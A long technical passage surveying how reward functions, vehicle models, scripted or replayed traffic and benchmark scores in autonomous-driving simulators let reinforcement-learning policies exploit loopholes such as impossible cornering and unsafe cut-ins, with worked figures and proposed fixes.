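One reward for crossing intersections gives −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying put and 0.8 for success. Crossing and staying put have the same expected reward when the probability of success, p, is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83, which is about five successful crossings for each crash. Each crossing is some 20 metres long, so a car that crashes every 110 metres would score as well by driving as by staying put. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, this would be true of a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States.

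The Tartu reward does better on the first of these two checks than on the second. Ignoring small terms, completing a 40-second trip at 10 metres per second with eight waypoints earns 2, crashing halfway earns 1 − 2 = −1, and staying parked earns 0. The break-even p is one third, or one crash every 400 metres. The true tolerance for crashes is somewhat lower, because a crashed car also loses rewards that the training method would have credited beyond the end of the episode. CaRL's reward fails even the check on preference order, since a crash halfway earns about 49 points and a parked car earns none.

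These figures describe what a reward permits. A trained policy may drive far more safely, because it usually loses more points by crashing than it gains. The figures matter when a policy must choose between a small risk and a long wait. For CARLA's original reward to require 100,000 km between crashes, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 100 million points.

Designers keep the crash penalty small because an untrained policy crashes constantly and may learn not to move at all if the penalty is too large. Jaeger and colleagues keep their terminal penalty low for this reason. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves, which seems better than leaving it low.

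They also found that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed rewarded particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre. All eight groups that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error. Tuning can remove an obvious loophole, but it also fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, so it may miss a loophole that appears only after longer training.

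Researchers have also begun to look inside trained policies. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) used 50 recorded Waymo scenes to compare policies trained with three different rewards but the same architecture and training data. The share of attention on the planned route differed by a factor of two between the minimal and complete rewards. Measuring attention could show that a policy attends little to something its reward was meant to teach, but it would not be enough to reveal that the policy drives around a stop line.

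### When benchmarks disagree

Jaeger and colleagues recommend a reward for which the policy that maximizes it also maximizes the benchmark's score. Designers must still choose a benchmark, and benchmarks differ in how they score basic traffic rules.

| Event | CARLA driving score | nuPlan closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Running a red light | Penalty | No term |
| Passing a stop sign | Penalty | No term |
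| Collision | Penalty even when another car hits the policy's car from behind | Penalty only if the policy is at fault |
| Harsh acceleration or braking | No term | Lowers the comfort mark |

A policy that runs a red light loses points in CARLA, but in nuPlan it loses points only if it also causes a collision or another penalized failure. The nuPlan version of CaRL does not receive stop signs as an input, because Jaeger and colleagues removed them to save computation.

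The detour through the oncoming lane, however, can lose marks, because nuPlan's score includes a check for driving against traffic, as Karnchanachari and colleagues describe. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes a closed-loop score of this kind that gives full marks for travelling less than 2 metres against traffic within a second, half marks for up to 6 metres and zero beyond that. A car that takes the detour at 10 metres per second fails the check, which brings its whole score to zero, while one that crosses the line at under 2 metres per second keeps full marks on it.

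The first version of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second driving plans, calculated driving direction but gave it no weight in the score. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical apart from direction. The wrong-way plans travelled 8.8 metres against traffic on average, but the mean difference in score was 0.00002.

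Developers also use this score as a reward. Training the planner ReCogDrive-2B on it raised the planner's score from 0.863 to 0.905 but lowered its direction mark from 0.980 to 0.967. A larger version showed the same pattern. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both measures, so a missing term does not always lead to worse behaviour. However, NoRD started from a much lower score, which left it more room to improve on both.

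A term in the score may not distinguish good driving from bad. nuPlan's comfort mark is pass-or-fail, so motion can become rougher without losing points as long as it stays within the limits. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the nuPlan score of a planner called Plan-R1 but also made its sharpest changes in acceleration more abrupt, while the comfort mark barely changed. NAVSIM's second version does count driving direction, and multiplies the rest of the score by the direction mark. When a planner used that revised score as its search objective, its direction compliance rose slightly.

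## Modelling the vehicle: physically impossible manoeuvres

The early Tartu policies could corner in physically impossible ways because of the vehicle model, the part of a simulator that turns steering and acceleration into motion. Many driving simulators use the kinematic bicycle model, in which a car never loses grip.

### The kinematic bicycle model

Each of the model's two wheels stands for a pair, front or rear. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy for a real test car in a version that follows the midpoint of the rear axle. At each step of length Δt, the simulator calculates

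x′ = x + v cos θ · Δt
y′ = y + v sin θ · Δt
θ′ = θ + (v / L) tan δ · Δt
v′ = v + a · Δt.

Here x and y give the position, θ the heading, v the speed and a the acceleration. L is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles, and δ is the angle of the front wheels. A car that holds its wheels at a constant angle follows a circle of radius

R = L / tan δ.

Speed does not appear in this formula, so the simulated car follows the same circle at walking pace and at motorway speed.

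Mass, friction and tyre forces don't appear in the equations either. A real tyre produces sideways force by pointing a few degrees away from its direction of travel, and beyond a certain angle it slides. Weight shifts to the outer wheels in a bend and to the front wheels under braking, which changes each tyre's grip. The suspension lets the body roll and pitch as the weight shifts. A real steering motor also needs time to turn the wheels, whereas a policy that chooses δ directly gets the new angle at once.

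The Tartu policies can turn the wheels by at most 38 degrees, which gives a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase a turning radius R of about 3.6 metres. Driving round this circle at speed v requires a sideways acceleration of v²/R, which at 10 metres per second is about 28 m/s², nearly three times gravity. Tyres with a friction coefficient of 1 can supply only 9.8 m/s², so the car can take the turn at no more than √(9.8 × 3.6), or about 5.9 metres per second.

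The circle itself is tighter than most cars can manage. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) gives a minimum radius of 4.5 to 6 metres for an ordinary saloon, and *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) calculates 4.79 metres for its test vehicle. Even at a radius of 4.79 metres, driving at 10 metres per second would require a lateral acceleration more than twice that of gravity.

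### What an impossible corner earns

The reward published for Tartu includes a comfort penalty of up to 0.01 for every step on which acceleration exceeds 3 m/s² in either direction. The penalty is flat, so a policy that corners at an impossible 28 m/s² loses no more reward per step than one that corners at 4 m/s².

A car approaching a right-angle turn on the 3.6-metre circle at 10 metres per second must slow to 3.3 metres per second to stay under the comfort threshold, then speed up again. This loses almost three seconds, or about 0.14 in waypoint rewards. If the car takes the turn at full speed, it finishes in six steps and incurs a comfort penalty of at most 0.06. The impossible turn therefore earns more reward even when the policy is set to give comfort the most weight.

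The fastest turn that real tyres allow, at 5.9 metres per second, scores worst. It loses about a second and incurs the comfort penalty for ten steps, which together lower its score by about 0.15.

### The friction circle

A car's tyres share their grip between turning, braking and accelerating. If μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity, the combined acceleration must satisfy

√(a_forward² + a_sideways²) ≤ μg.

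Plotted against each other, a car's possible longitudinal and lateral accelerations fill a circle of radius μg, called the friction circle. With a friction coefficient μ of 1, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² has only 5.7 m/s² left for turning.

Sisask and colleagues added this limit to PufferDrive. They draw a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle, which the policy cannot observe. When the policy's action falls outside the circle, the simulator restricts the acceleration and the car understeers, following a wider curve than its wheels are steered for. In the example above, with μ = 1, the radius grows from 3.6 to 10.2 metres. After a right-angle turn, the car is 6.6 metres further out than it would have been without the limit, or about two lane widths. It will probably hit something or leave the road, so the policy now has an incentive to brake before the bend.

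They mention the impossible speeds as an observation from early experiments and give no counts from before or after the change. The counts hardly matter, because the simulator now enforces the limit whatever the policy does. The limit is still much simpler than the behaviour of a real tyre. A real tyre loses some grip when the driver turns the wheel too far, but the simulated car keeps its maximum grip at any steering angle beyond the limit and cannot spin. A policy could therefore learn to put the wheels on full lock whenever it corners near the limit, which would be a bad habit on a real road.

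### Where the bicycle model breaks down

The bicycle model becomes inaccurate well before the tyres slide. In *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018) compared it with a much more detailed simulated car, which includes tyre slip, load transfer, body roll and pitch, and the spin of each wheel. They drove the detailed car round curves of constant radius at different speeds and recorded the steering angle it needed. In the bicycle model that angle depends only on the radius, so any change with speed is an error in the model. They concluded that sideways acceleration should stay below 0.5μg, or half the available grip.

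For the 3.6-metre circle on a dry road, this means a top speed of 4.2 metres per second. Polack and colleagues use the rule to derive a maximum steering angle that decreases with speed. For a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase, evenly balanced front to rear, and μ = 1, the maximum is about 30 degrees at 5 metres per second, 8 degrees at 10 and 2 degrees at 20. The Tartu policies can choose 38 degrees at any speed.

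The threshold comes from comparing two simulations on steady curves, so it may be too generous for a sudden swerve, where load transfer and steering delay matter more. It has still become a standard rule, and *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites it to justify using the bicycle model for motion planning.

### Steering that flips from lock to lock

The missing steering delay can also make the driving unrealistic, because a policy that picks a new steering angle every tenth of a second can go from full left to full right in one step. Steinecker and colleagues let their policy choose only how fast the steering angle changes, up to 0.5 radians per second, which they describe as a conservative limit for their real car. At that rate, going from 38 degrees left to 38 degrees right takes about 2.7 seconds.

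In robot racing, policies that drive small cars well in simulation often weave rapidly from side to side on the real car. *Latent Imagination Facilitates Zero-Shot Transfer in Autonomous Racing* (2021) experimented with penalties that discourage strong steering. In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026), Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues write that the earlier paper treated the weaving as a feature of time-optimal control, where the fastest solution often switches between extremes. They instead blame the simulator, which models steering-motor delay, load transfer and tyre scrubbing poorly, so a full steering reversal that would destabilise a real car has no ill effect in simulation.

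The policy earns up to 5 points per step for using the throttle and loses 2 when it steers from full lock on one side to full lock on the other. It stopped making these reversals within the first 50,000 of 20 million training steps. On a one-tenth-scale car, it then took a right-angle corner at up to 5 metres per second without weaving.

Sivashangaran and colleagues argue that the penalty leaves simulated performance unchanged, so the reversals cannot have been the fastest way to drive. Their published comparison of rewards does not test this, because every variant includes the penalty. If they are right, the reversals are only a borderline exploit, because the simulator scored them the same as smooth steering. The two differ greatly on a real car, but nothing in training favoured the smooth steering.

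The penalty also has a possible loophole. Steering commands run from −1 to 1, but the published formula turns any command beyond 0.36 in either direction into full lock. The penalty applies only when the product of two successive commands is exactly −1. As published, these rules would let a policy alternate between 0.9 and −0.9, swinging the wheels from lock to lock at every step without penalty. The real car drove smoothly, which suggests that the trained policy did not exploit this loophole, but limiting the steering rate would close it.

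### Measuring infeasible motion

Waymax has a metric for physically impossible driving, called kinematic infeasibility. It takes two successive states and estimates the acceleration and the curvature of the path between them:

acceleration = change in speed / Δt
curvature = change in heading / distance travelled.

A step counts as infeasible if the acceleration exceeds 6 m/s² or the curvature exceeds 0.3 per metre (a turning radius under 3.3 metres). An episode counts as infeasible if any of its steps is infeasible.

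By this measure, human drivers do far worse than trained policies. Their recorded drives are infeasible in 4.33 per cent of episodes, while Sisask and colleagues report 0.10 per cent for both of their policies and 0.14 per cent for Gigaflow.

Measurement noise is the most likely explanation. When Waymax replays a recording by moving the car from one logged position to the next, it calculates speed from the differences between positions. If a car is moving at constant speed and one logged position is three centimetres off, the estimated speed jumps up and then down, and the apparent acceleration reaches 6 m/s². Curvature is just as sensitive at low speed. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers three centimetres in a step, so a heading error of half a degree is enough to reach the limit. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), which uses the same curvature limit, sets curvature to zero below 0.6 metres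 per second because estimates at those speeds are unstable. One bad step out of 80 is enough to flag an episode, so the 4.33 per cent could come from as few as one step in 1,850.

Fu and colleagues also replayed the same drives through a bicycle model, choosing at each step the acceleration and steering that best matched the recording. The infeasibility rate fell to zero, partly because they had set the limits just above the largest values in recordings fitted this way. But the cars stayed within four centimetres of their recorded positions on average, so a small correction was enough to remove every violation.

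The share of infeasible episodes depends heavily on the form of a policy's actions. Fu and colleagues trained cloned policies that moved the car by choosing a change in position. When the policy could choose any value, 0.18 per cent of episodes were infeasible. When it had to choose from a fixed list, 66 per cent were infeasible, probably because rounding each movement to a listed value made the speed jump. When cloned policies steered a bicycle model, no episodes were infeasible.

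The Tartu policies can't accelerate or brake harder than 4 m/s², which is below Waymax's limit. Their sharpest turn, with a 2.8-metre wheelbase, has a curvature of 0.28 per metre, also within its limit. Waymax never checks sideways acceleration, so it counts this turn as feasible at 10 metres per second, even though the car would need a sideways acceleration nearly three times that of gravity. The low infeasibility rates are therefore no evidence that a policy's cornering is realistic. Multiplying curvature by the square of the speed and comparing the result with μg would catch the impossible turn.

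### Choosing a vehicle model

The fix that needs the least computation keeps the kinematic model and adds limits, which take only a few extra calculations per vehicle. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a self-play system from Applied Intuition, uses several limits at once. Its policy chooses jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The simulator clips the sideways acceleration to 4 m/s², converts it to a steering angle, and limits that angle to about 32 degrees and its rate of change to 0.6 radians per second. At the default settings, a car needs two seconds to go from its hardest left turn to its hardest right turn, so the policy cannot reverse the steering at every step. Chang and colleagues report that Gigaflow's cars also take jerk as their input.

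The table compares how fast different limits would let a car drive round the 3.6-metre circle.

| Limit on sideways acceleration | Top speed |
|---|---|
| None | Unlimited |
| Friction cap, μ = 1.3 | 6.8 m/s |
| Friction cap, μ = 1 | 5.9 m/s |
| Friction cap, μ = 0.7 | 5.0 m/s |
| Half the available grip, μ = 1 | 4.2 m/s |
| 4 m/s², as in SHRED | 3.8 m/s |
| 3 m/s², the Tartu comfort threshold | 3.3 m/s |

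SHRED's limit of 4 m/s² keeps the car within the range where the bicycle model is accurate if μ is at least about 0.8, but it is too high for a slippery road. On a dry road, the limits make the simulated car less capable than a real one. It cannot brake harder than 5 m/s², about half of what good tyres allow, so training never includes a full emergency stop.

A dynamic model calculates tyre forces explicitly. Racing teams often use the Pacejka formula,

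F = D sin(C arctan(Bα)),

where F is the sideways force and α is the slip angle, the angle between the direction a tyre points and the direction it moves. D sets the maximum grip, while B and C set the shape of the curve. For typical tyres the force rises, peaks and then falls, so turning the wheel too far costs grip. That removes the incentive that the friction cap leaves in place.

A simpler tyre model makes force proportional to slip angle. The force then has no maximum, so a policy could again learn to corner at impossible speeds. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) cites studies that limit the linear model to 0.2g or 0.4g of sideways acceleration, below the 0.5g allowed for the kinematic model on a dry road. A more complicated model is therefore not necessarily safer to train in.

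The main difficulty with a dynamic model is measuring the car. *BayesRace* (2020) notes that a kinematic model needs only two lengths, which are easy to measure, while a dynamic model requires several tests to determine the tyre, drivetrain and friction parameters. Steinecker and colleagues consider accurate modelling infeasible because tyre behaviour changes with temperature, pressure and load. Any wrong parameter adds a new artefact to the simulation. Dynamic models also tend to become unstable at very low speeds, where the slip calculation divides by a number close to zero. This is a problem for simulating city driving, where cars stop often. *Numerically Stable Dynamic Bicycle Model for Discrete-time Control* (2020) proposes a version intended to avoid it.

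A better tyre formula alone might slow training only modestly, unless it also required much shorter time steps. In Waymax's timings on an ordinary processor, moving all the vehicles took 0.9 of the 131 milliseconds needed for a step, and most of the rest went on checks such as whether a car had left the road. On a graphics card running 16 scenes, movement took about a fifth of the time. A full three-dimensional physics engine would slow training more. The racing policy's 20 million steps took 48 hours, or about 116 steps per second, compared with over a million per second in GPUDrive, though much of GPUDrive's speed comes from running many scenes in parallel.

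Designers can also change the reward instead of the physics. Steinecker and colleagues calculate the highest speed at which a bend stays within a chosen sideways acceleration, and their policy earns no extra progress reward for exceeding it. Further penalties grow with acceleration, steering rate and sudden changes in either. These changes don't slow the simulator, and they avoid the flaw in Tartu's flat comfort penalty. But the simulated car can still make the impossible turn. Their policy only had to follow a path without other traffic. In traffic, a policy might incur a brief penalty to avoid a much larger one for a collision, and so learn to rely on an emergency swerve that no real car could perform.

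A fourth option is to have the policy plan a path and leave the driving to a conventional controller. Steinecker and colleagues trained a second network to copy their policy and predict its next four seconds of acceleration and steering. During real driving, software moves a virtual car according to the bicycle equations, and the controller steers the real car along the virtual car's path. If the real car falls too far behind, the virtual car skips an update, and if the real car gets ahead, the virtual car takes two at once. The policy therefore doesn't need to account for how the real steering and tyres respond. Training runs as fast as before, but the real car lags the virtual one by 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

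The controller can correct small differences between the two cars, but it cannot give the tyres more grip. Polack and colleagues warn that a planner working outside the valid range of its model may produce a path that no controller can follow. The controller also typically doesn't account for obstacles, because the planned path is supposed to be safe. A policy that learned to take the 3.6-metre turn at 10 metres per second would still send the car wide, so this arrangement needs the same limits on speed and steering as the others.

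## Filling the road with scripted or replayed traffic

A policy trained in a simulator with realistic tyres can still learn to drive badly if the cars around it don't behave like real ones. Log replay and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) need the least computation to fill a simulated road, because neither has to run a neural network for every car at every step. But replayed cars never respond to the policy, and IDM cars respond faster and more reliably than any person could.

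### Log replay

A replayed car repeats a drive in which its driver was responding to the person driving the recording vehicle. The traffic looks sensible as long as the policy does roughly what that person did. If the policy does something else, the other cars still move as they did around the original driver.

Suppose the original driver kept to 15 metres per second with another car 20 metres behind, and the policy slows to 10 because a pedestrian might step out. The replayed car closes the gap at 5 metres per second and hits the policy's car after four seconds, whereas a real driver would have slowed down too. *DriveZero*'s published collision penalty does not depend on who was at fault, so replay encourages a policy to keep pace with the recording even where caution would be better on the road.

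Replay can also make careless driving look safe. If an oncoming car waited at a junction for the original driver to turn left, the replayed car waits no matter what the policy does, so the policy can turn without checking whether the other car is giving way and never have an accident.

The recorded motion of other cars also reveals what the original driver did. If the car behind starts to brake, the original driver probably braked as well, perhaps for something the policy cannot see yet, so a policy could learn to brake whenever the car behind does. On a real road, the car behind is reacting to the policy's own car, so its braking is weak evidence about the road ahead. It is unclear how much trained policies rely on such cues.

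Goals can reveal the same information more directly. In training, *DriveZero* takes them from places the recorded car later reached, and the policy earns a bonus of 0.5 for reaching them. If the human driver spent the whole recording waiting at a red light, the goals lie short of the junction. On the road, the goals come from the planned route, which doesn't contain this hint.

Cars that enter a recording late cause another problem, because they may appear on top of the policy's car if it has strayed from the original path. *DriveZero* admits a late car only if the policy's car is within 5 metres and about 20 degrees of its recorded position and heading, and the new car would not hit anything. This prevents some absurd crashes, but it also lets a policy meet less traffic by straying further from the recording.

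Evaluators can correct for some of replay's unfairness by asking who caused each crash. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports at-fault collisions separately, because replayed cars can run into the policy's car from behind. The choice of measure can change which policy looks safer. In replayed traffic, a policy anchored to ten minutes of human driving collided more often than one with no anchor (3.9 per cent against 2.7) but was at fault less often (1.4 per cent against 2.1). The margins of error are around half a percentage point, so the reversal may partly be chance.

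### The Intelligent Driver Model

Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published IDM in 2000, in a study of congested traffic. It sets a car's acceleration to

a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + v Δv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its preferred speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap, s\*, grows with v and Δv. The remaining parameters are the minimum gap s₀, the time headway T, the maximum acceleration a and the comfortable braking rate b. When the actual gap is much shorter than the desired one, the last term in the brackets dominates and the car brakes.

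Consider a policy that cuts in at 8 metres per second, 5 metres ahead of an IDM car doing 15. Typical parameters are a minimum gap of 2 metres, a headway of 1.5 seconds, an acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s². The desired gap is then

2 + 15 × 1.5 + 15 × 7 / (2√2) ≈ 61.6 metres.

If the IDM car was driving at its preferred speed, the first two terms in the brackets cancel, and the formula gives a deceleration of (61.6/5)², or about 152 m/s². That is more than fifteen times gravity and would stop the car within a tenth of a second, so there is no crash and the policy gains a place in the lane.

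The formula has no limit on braking, so a programmer has to add one. The exploit still works with a realistic limit of 8 m/s², because the IDM car starts braking at once. It loses its excess 7 m/s in 0.9 seconds and closes only 3.1 metres of the 5-metre gap. A human driver who needs one second to react would hit the policy's car after 0.7 seconds, before touching the brake.

The table shows how large a gap the policy needs if it holds its speed at 8 metres per second.

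| Car behind, doing 15 m/s | Smallest gap without a crash |
|---|---|
| IDM, no braking limit | Under 1 m |
| IDM, braking limited to 8 m/s² | 3.1 m |
| Human, 1 s reaction, braking at 8 m/s² | 10.1 m |
| Human, 1 s reaction, braking at 4 m/s² | 13.1 m |
| Log replay | No gap is large enough |

A policy trained in IDM traffic can therefore learn to accept gaps a third as long as a human driver would need, mostly because IDM cars have no reaction time. Checking the simulator's code for a braking limit is worthwhile, but delaying each car's response by about a second would do more to correct this. A reward term for time to collision would also discourage the cut-in if it counted cars approaching from behind.

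IDM traffic may even leave a policy no way to merge except by forcing its way in. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Planners Meet Reality* that an IDM car follows the vehicle ahead and cannot react to vehicles in adjacent lanes. It won't slow down for a car waiting alongside with its indicator on, as some human drivers would. It also does nothing while the policy edges towards its lane, then brakes perfectly once the policy is in front.

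IDM drivers are also too similar. Rahmani and colleagues write that such models capture the overall behaviour of traffic but poorly reproduce the differences between individual drivers. A policy trained only among IDM cars never has to allow for a driver distracted by a phone.

*DriveZero* partly addresses this by mixing the two kinds of traffic. In the half of its scenes that use replay, the cut-in would cause a collision unless the policy accelerated quickly enough, so the manoeuvre is no longer reliably rewarded. Mixing works less well if the policy can tell the two kinds apart, which it might be able to do because it observes the last 0.8 seconds of each car's motion.

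The simulator also makes some cars ahead brake without warning. At the start of an episode, each vehicle in front of the policy has a 3 per cent chance of being selected. At every step, a selected vehicle has a 5 per cent chance of braking to a stop, at up to 10 m/s², so on average it brakes after about four seconds. This is a mild version of the traffic that other researchers build specifically to make policies fail. The sudden braking teaches the policy to keep its distance from the car ahead, but not to leave room for the car behind.

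### Who caused the collisions

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) examine every collision that their policy, trained in the large self-play system Gigaflow, had in two benchmarks. They trained it without replayed or IDM cars, so it had no opportunity to adapt to the flaws of either. They count 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. They blame 55.6 per cent on IDM cars, some of which swerved straight into the policy's car. Another 41.7 per cent happened in scenes that began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian. They consider the remaining five collisions, or 2.7 per cent, avoidable and the policy's fault.

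The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls only a car's speed, so it should not make cars swerve. They probably swerve in Waymax because they follow the paths of the recorded drivers, whereas IDM cars in nuPlan follow the centre of the lane. If a recorded driver changed lanes, the simulated car will do the same, even if the policy's car is now in the way.

The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, including vehicles that appeared inside the policy's car. In four, a replayed pedestrian walked into the car while it was stationary or taking evasive action. In the other two, another vehicle ran a red light.

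The developers had an interest in clearing their own policy of blame. Whether a crash was avoidable is a matter of judgement, and a more cautious driver might have avoided some of those swerving cars or expected someone to run the red light. The developers published videos of the infractions, so others can check. There is much less doubt about the scenes that start with a collision, which account for 78 of the 187.

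If their classification is even roughly right, collision rates this low depend mostly on the simulator. A policy that went from 187 collisions to 150 might have become a better driver or learned to dodge IDM cars. The problem is worse in training, because a policy in this traffic would receive penalties for more than a hundred crashes caused by other cars for every five of its own, and it would adjust its driving to avoid all of them.

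### Scripted scenarios in CARLA

CARLA adds staged events to its rule-based traffic, in which a pedestrian steps out or a parked car pulls into the lane when the policy's car comes near. These scripts guarantee that a policy meets dangerous situations, but the same few events recur in almost the same form.

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) investigated what a planner learns from them. Their planner receives a simple map and boxes for the surrounding objects, so they could move one object at a time and see how the planned path changed. They trained it to imitate PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that can solve all the scenarios. The trained planner achieved a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes, higher than any other learned planner they compared it with.

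The planner correctly steered round roadworks in its own lane, but it made the same manoeuvre when the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane or off to the side. When they left the warning sign in the lane but removed the cones behind it, the planner drove on as if the road were clear. It had learned to respond to cones with a fixed manoeuvre, wherever they were.

The policy also used the angle of its own car as a shortcut for deciding when to overtake. The expert pulls out only when the oncoming lane is free, so in the training data the road is always clear once the car has begun to turn out. Gerstenecker and colleagues manually rotated the car in four scenarios with oncoming traffic. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped from waiting to normal driving, even though other cars were still approaching. The researchers had already shifted and rotated the car in some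 of the training data, which reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The most revealing case is a scenario in which a parked car cuts in. The parked cars are arranged in a way that occurs nowhere else in CARLA, so the planner can recognise the scene and brake before anything moves. But CARLA uses the approaching car's speed to time when the parked car pulls out, so braking early delays the cut-in. The planner's car then gets closer to the parked car than it ever did in training. At distances under 6 metres, the planner plans to drive at 36 km/h into the side of the car that is pulling out.

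Scripted pedestrians caused a similar deadlock. They waited for the car to approach before crossing, while the planner waited for them to cross. The researchers solved this by hiding stationary pedestrians from the planner, which would be unsafe on a real car.

These failures are not exploits in the strict sense, because the planner was trained by imitation, without a reward. Some come from the expert's rigid habits rather than from CARLA, and Gerstenecker and colleagues caution that they may not carry over to other simulators. Reinforcement learning would probably fix the crash with the parked car, since the policy would experience late cut-ins and be penalized for them. But it would give the policy no incentive to drop the early braking, which works every time in CARLA. On real streets, a policy that recognises danger by a particular row of parked cars would miss danger wherever that row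 was absent.

After a crash, the imitation-trained planner often kept accelerating because its data contained no crashes. Gerstenecker and colleagues note that this can raise the CARLA score, because the car may push free and finish its route despite the extra penalties. A policy trained with that score as its reward could therefore learn to accelerate after crashes.

### Changing the traffic between training and testing

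If a policy has adapted to one kind of traffic, its score should fall in another. This is easy to check in nuPlan, which scores the same scenes with replayed cars and with IDM cars. The table gives the Val14 results reported in *DriveZero*. Diffusion Planner and PLUTO learned by imitation, PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner built on IDM, and CaRL is the policy that Jaeger and colleagues trained with their simple reward.

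| Driver | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded human drive | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| PLUTO | 89.0 | 80.0 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 93.1 |
| *DriveZero*'s reinforcement-learning policy | 95.2 | 94.3 |

The recorded human drive loses 13 points although it is the same drive. Part of the loss is an artefact of the test, because a recording cannot brake for an IDM car that turns up in an unexpected place. The imitation planners can brake but still lose 7 to 9 points, while the rule-based planner and the two trained by reinforcement learning lose less than one.

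This could mean that imitation produces planners that cope badly when other cars react, or that IDM cars create situations that do not occur among human drivers. In the second case, a planner that handles those situations well has only learned to drive among IDM cars. *DriveZero* trained on IDM scenes, so its small loss does not show that it would do well among people. Its developers think that nuPlan does not reward natural interaction, and switched on self-play when they trained a version for real cars.

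One small result suggests that IDM traffic can also compensate for bad driving. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested a planner that drives straight ahead at constant speed, whatever is in front of it. It scored 0.32 out of 1 in replayed traffic and 0.37 in IDM traffic, probably because the IDM cars behind it braked.

### Learned traffic and its cost

The obvious remedy is traffic that behaves like people. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes SMART, a widely used traffic model that works much like a language model. SMART divides motion into short standard pieces (1,024 in the nuPlan version) and predicts each road user's next piece from the road layout and everyone's recent movements. Because it was trained on human driving, its cars can hesitate, make room for others or fail to make room.

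In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) generated traffic with a diffusion model, which produces trajectories by gradually removing noise from random ones. They compared this traffic with IDM traffic in eight-second simulations of difficult nuPlan scenes, using Diffusion Planner to drive the test car in every run.

| | Recorded traffic | IDM | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of trajectories (entropy) | 0.988 | 0.841 | 0.987 |
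| Surrounding vehicles leaving the road | 4.4% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Collisions between surrounding vehicles | 0.40% | 0.17% | 0.44% |
| Collisions with the test car | 1.5% | 2.3% | 1.5% |

IDM cars stayed on the road and rarely hit one another, but they hit the test car more often than the learned cars did. Peng and colleagues attribute this to IDM responding only to the vehicle ahead. The learned traffic is close to the recordings on every measure, but the measures are averages over ordinary driving, and the researchers chose them to evaluate their own model.

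More realistic traffic changes the benchmark results. Hagedorn and colleagues put SMART into nuPlan and compared 14 planners. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), a motion-planning paper, reports their finding that IDM overestimates performance, by amounts that differ enough between planners to change the ranking. Learned planners also did better relative to rule-based ones in Peng and colleagues' traffic, which supports the suspicion that IDM favours planners built around it.

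The same planning paper suggests that part of the change in ranking may come from the scoring rather than the traffic. Some metrics depend on how closely a planner matches the recorded drive. That drive becomes harder to follow as the traffic reacts more, so a planner's score can fall even if it drives well.

Learned traffic takes a lot of computation because a network must run for every car it controls. Peng and colleagues reduce this by applying their model only to the cars most likely to interact with the test car, judged by distance, relative speed and heading, while the rest replay the log. Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies on 20 billion steps in 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card, whereas training for SPACeR, an earlier self-play method that used SMART as an anchor and not as traffic, stopped at 1 billion steps. They attribute this largely to the computation needed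 to run SMART.

Learned traffic can also be exploited. Few human drivers cut in 5 metres ahead of a car that is going twice as fast, so a model trained on recordings has little data on how the faster driver would react. If it predicts hard, instant braking, the policy will learn the same cut-in as before. SMART also makes mistakes of its own. A version trained on the full Waymo data had a collision rate of 6.1 per cent when Cornelisse and colleagues let it control every road user.

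Testing needs far less computation than training. Running all 1,118 Val14 scenes for 15 seconds each at ten steps a second takes about 170,000 steps, compared with billions for training. A developer who only has enough computing power to train with IDM and replay can still test the finished policy in learned traffic, and can add a reaction delay to the IDM cars to see whether the policy's merges still succeed.

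## Training against copies of the policy

In self-play, one network drives every car on the simulated road. Each car receives its own observations and reward, and each training update uses the experience of all the cars. The policy controls the traffic instead of a script or recording, so the other cars drive better as the policy improves.

Training a policy against copies of itself removes scripted traffic as a target. A policy can cut in on an IDM car repeatedly because the car's formula never changes. A copy of the policy loses reward if it crashes, so the network also learns to handle cars that cut in. Tricks that depend on other cars not adapting tend to stop working.

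Copies still differ from people, and one difference is that they react faster. In Gigaflow, each car makes a new decision every 0.3 seconds during training and can brake at up to 5 m/s². If the policy cuts in at 8 m/s ahead of a copy travelling at 15 m/s, the copy needs a gap of roughly 7 metres to avoid a crash. A person who brakes just as hard after a one-second reaction needs about 12 metres.

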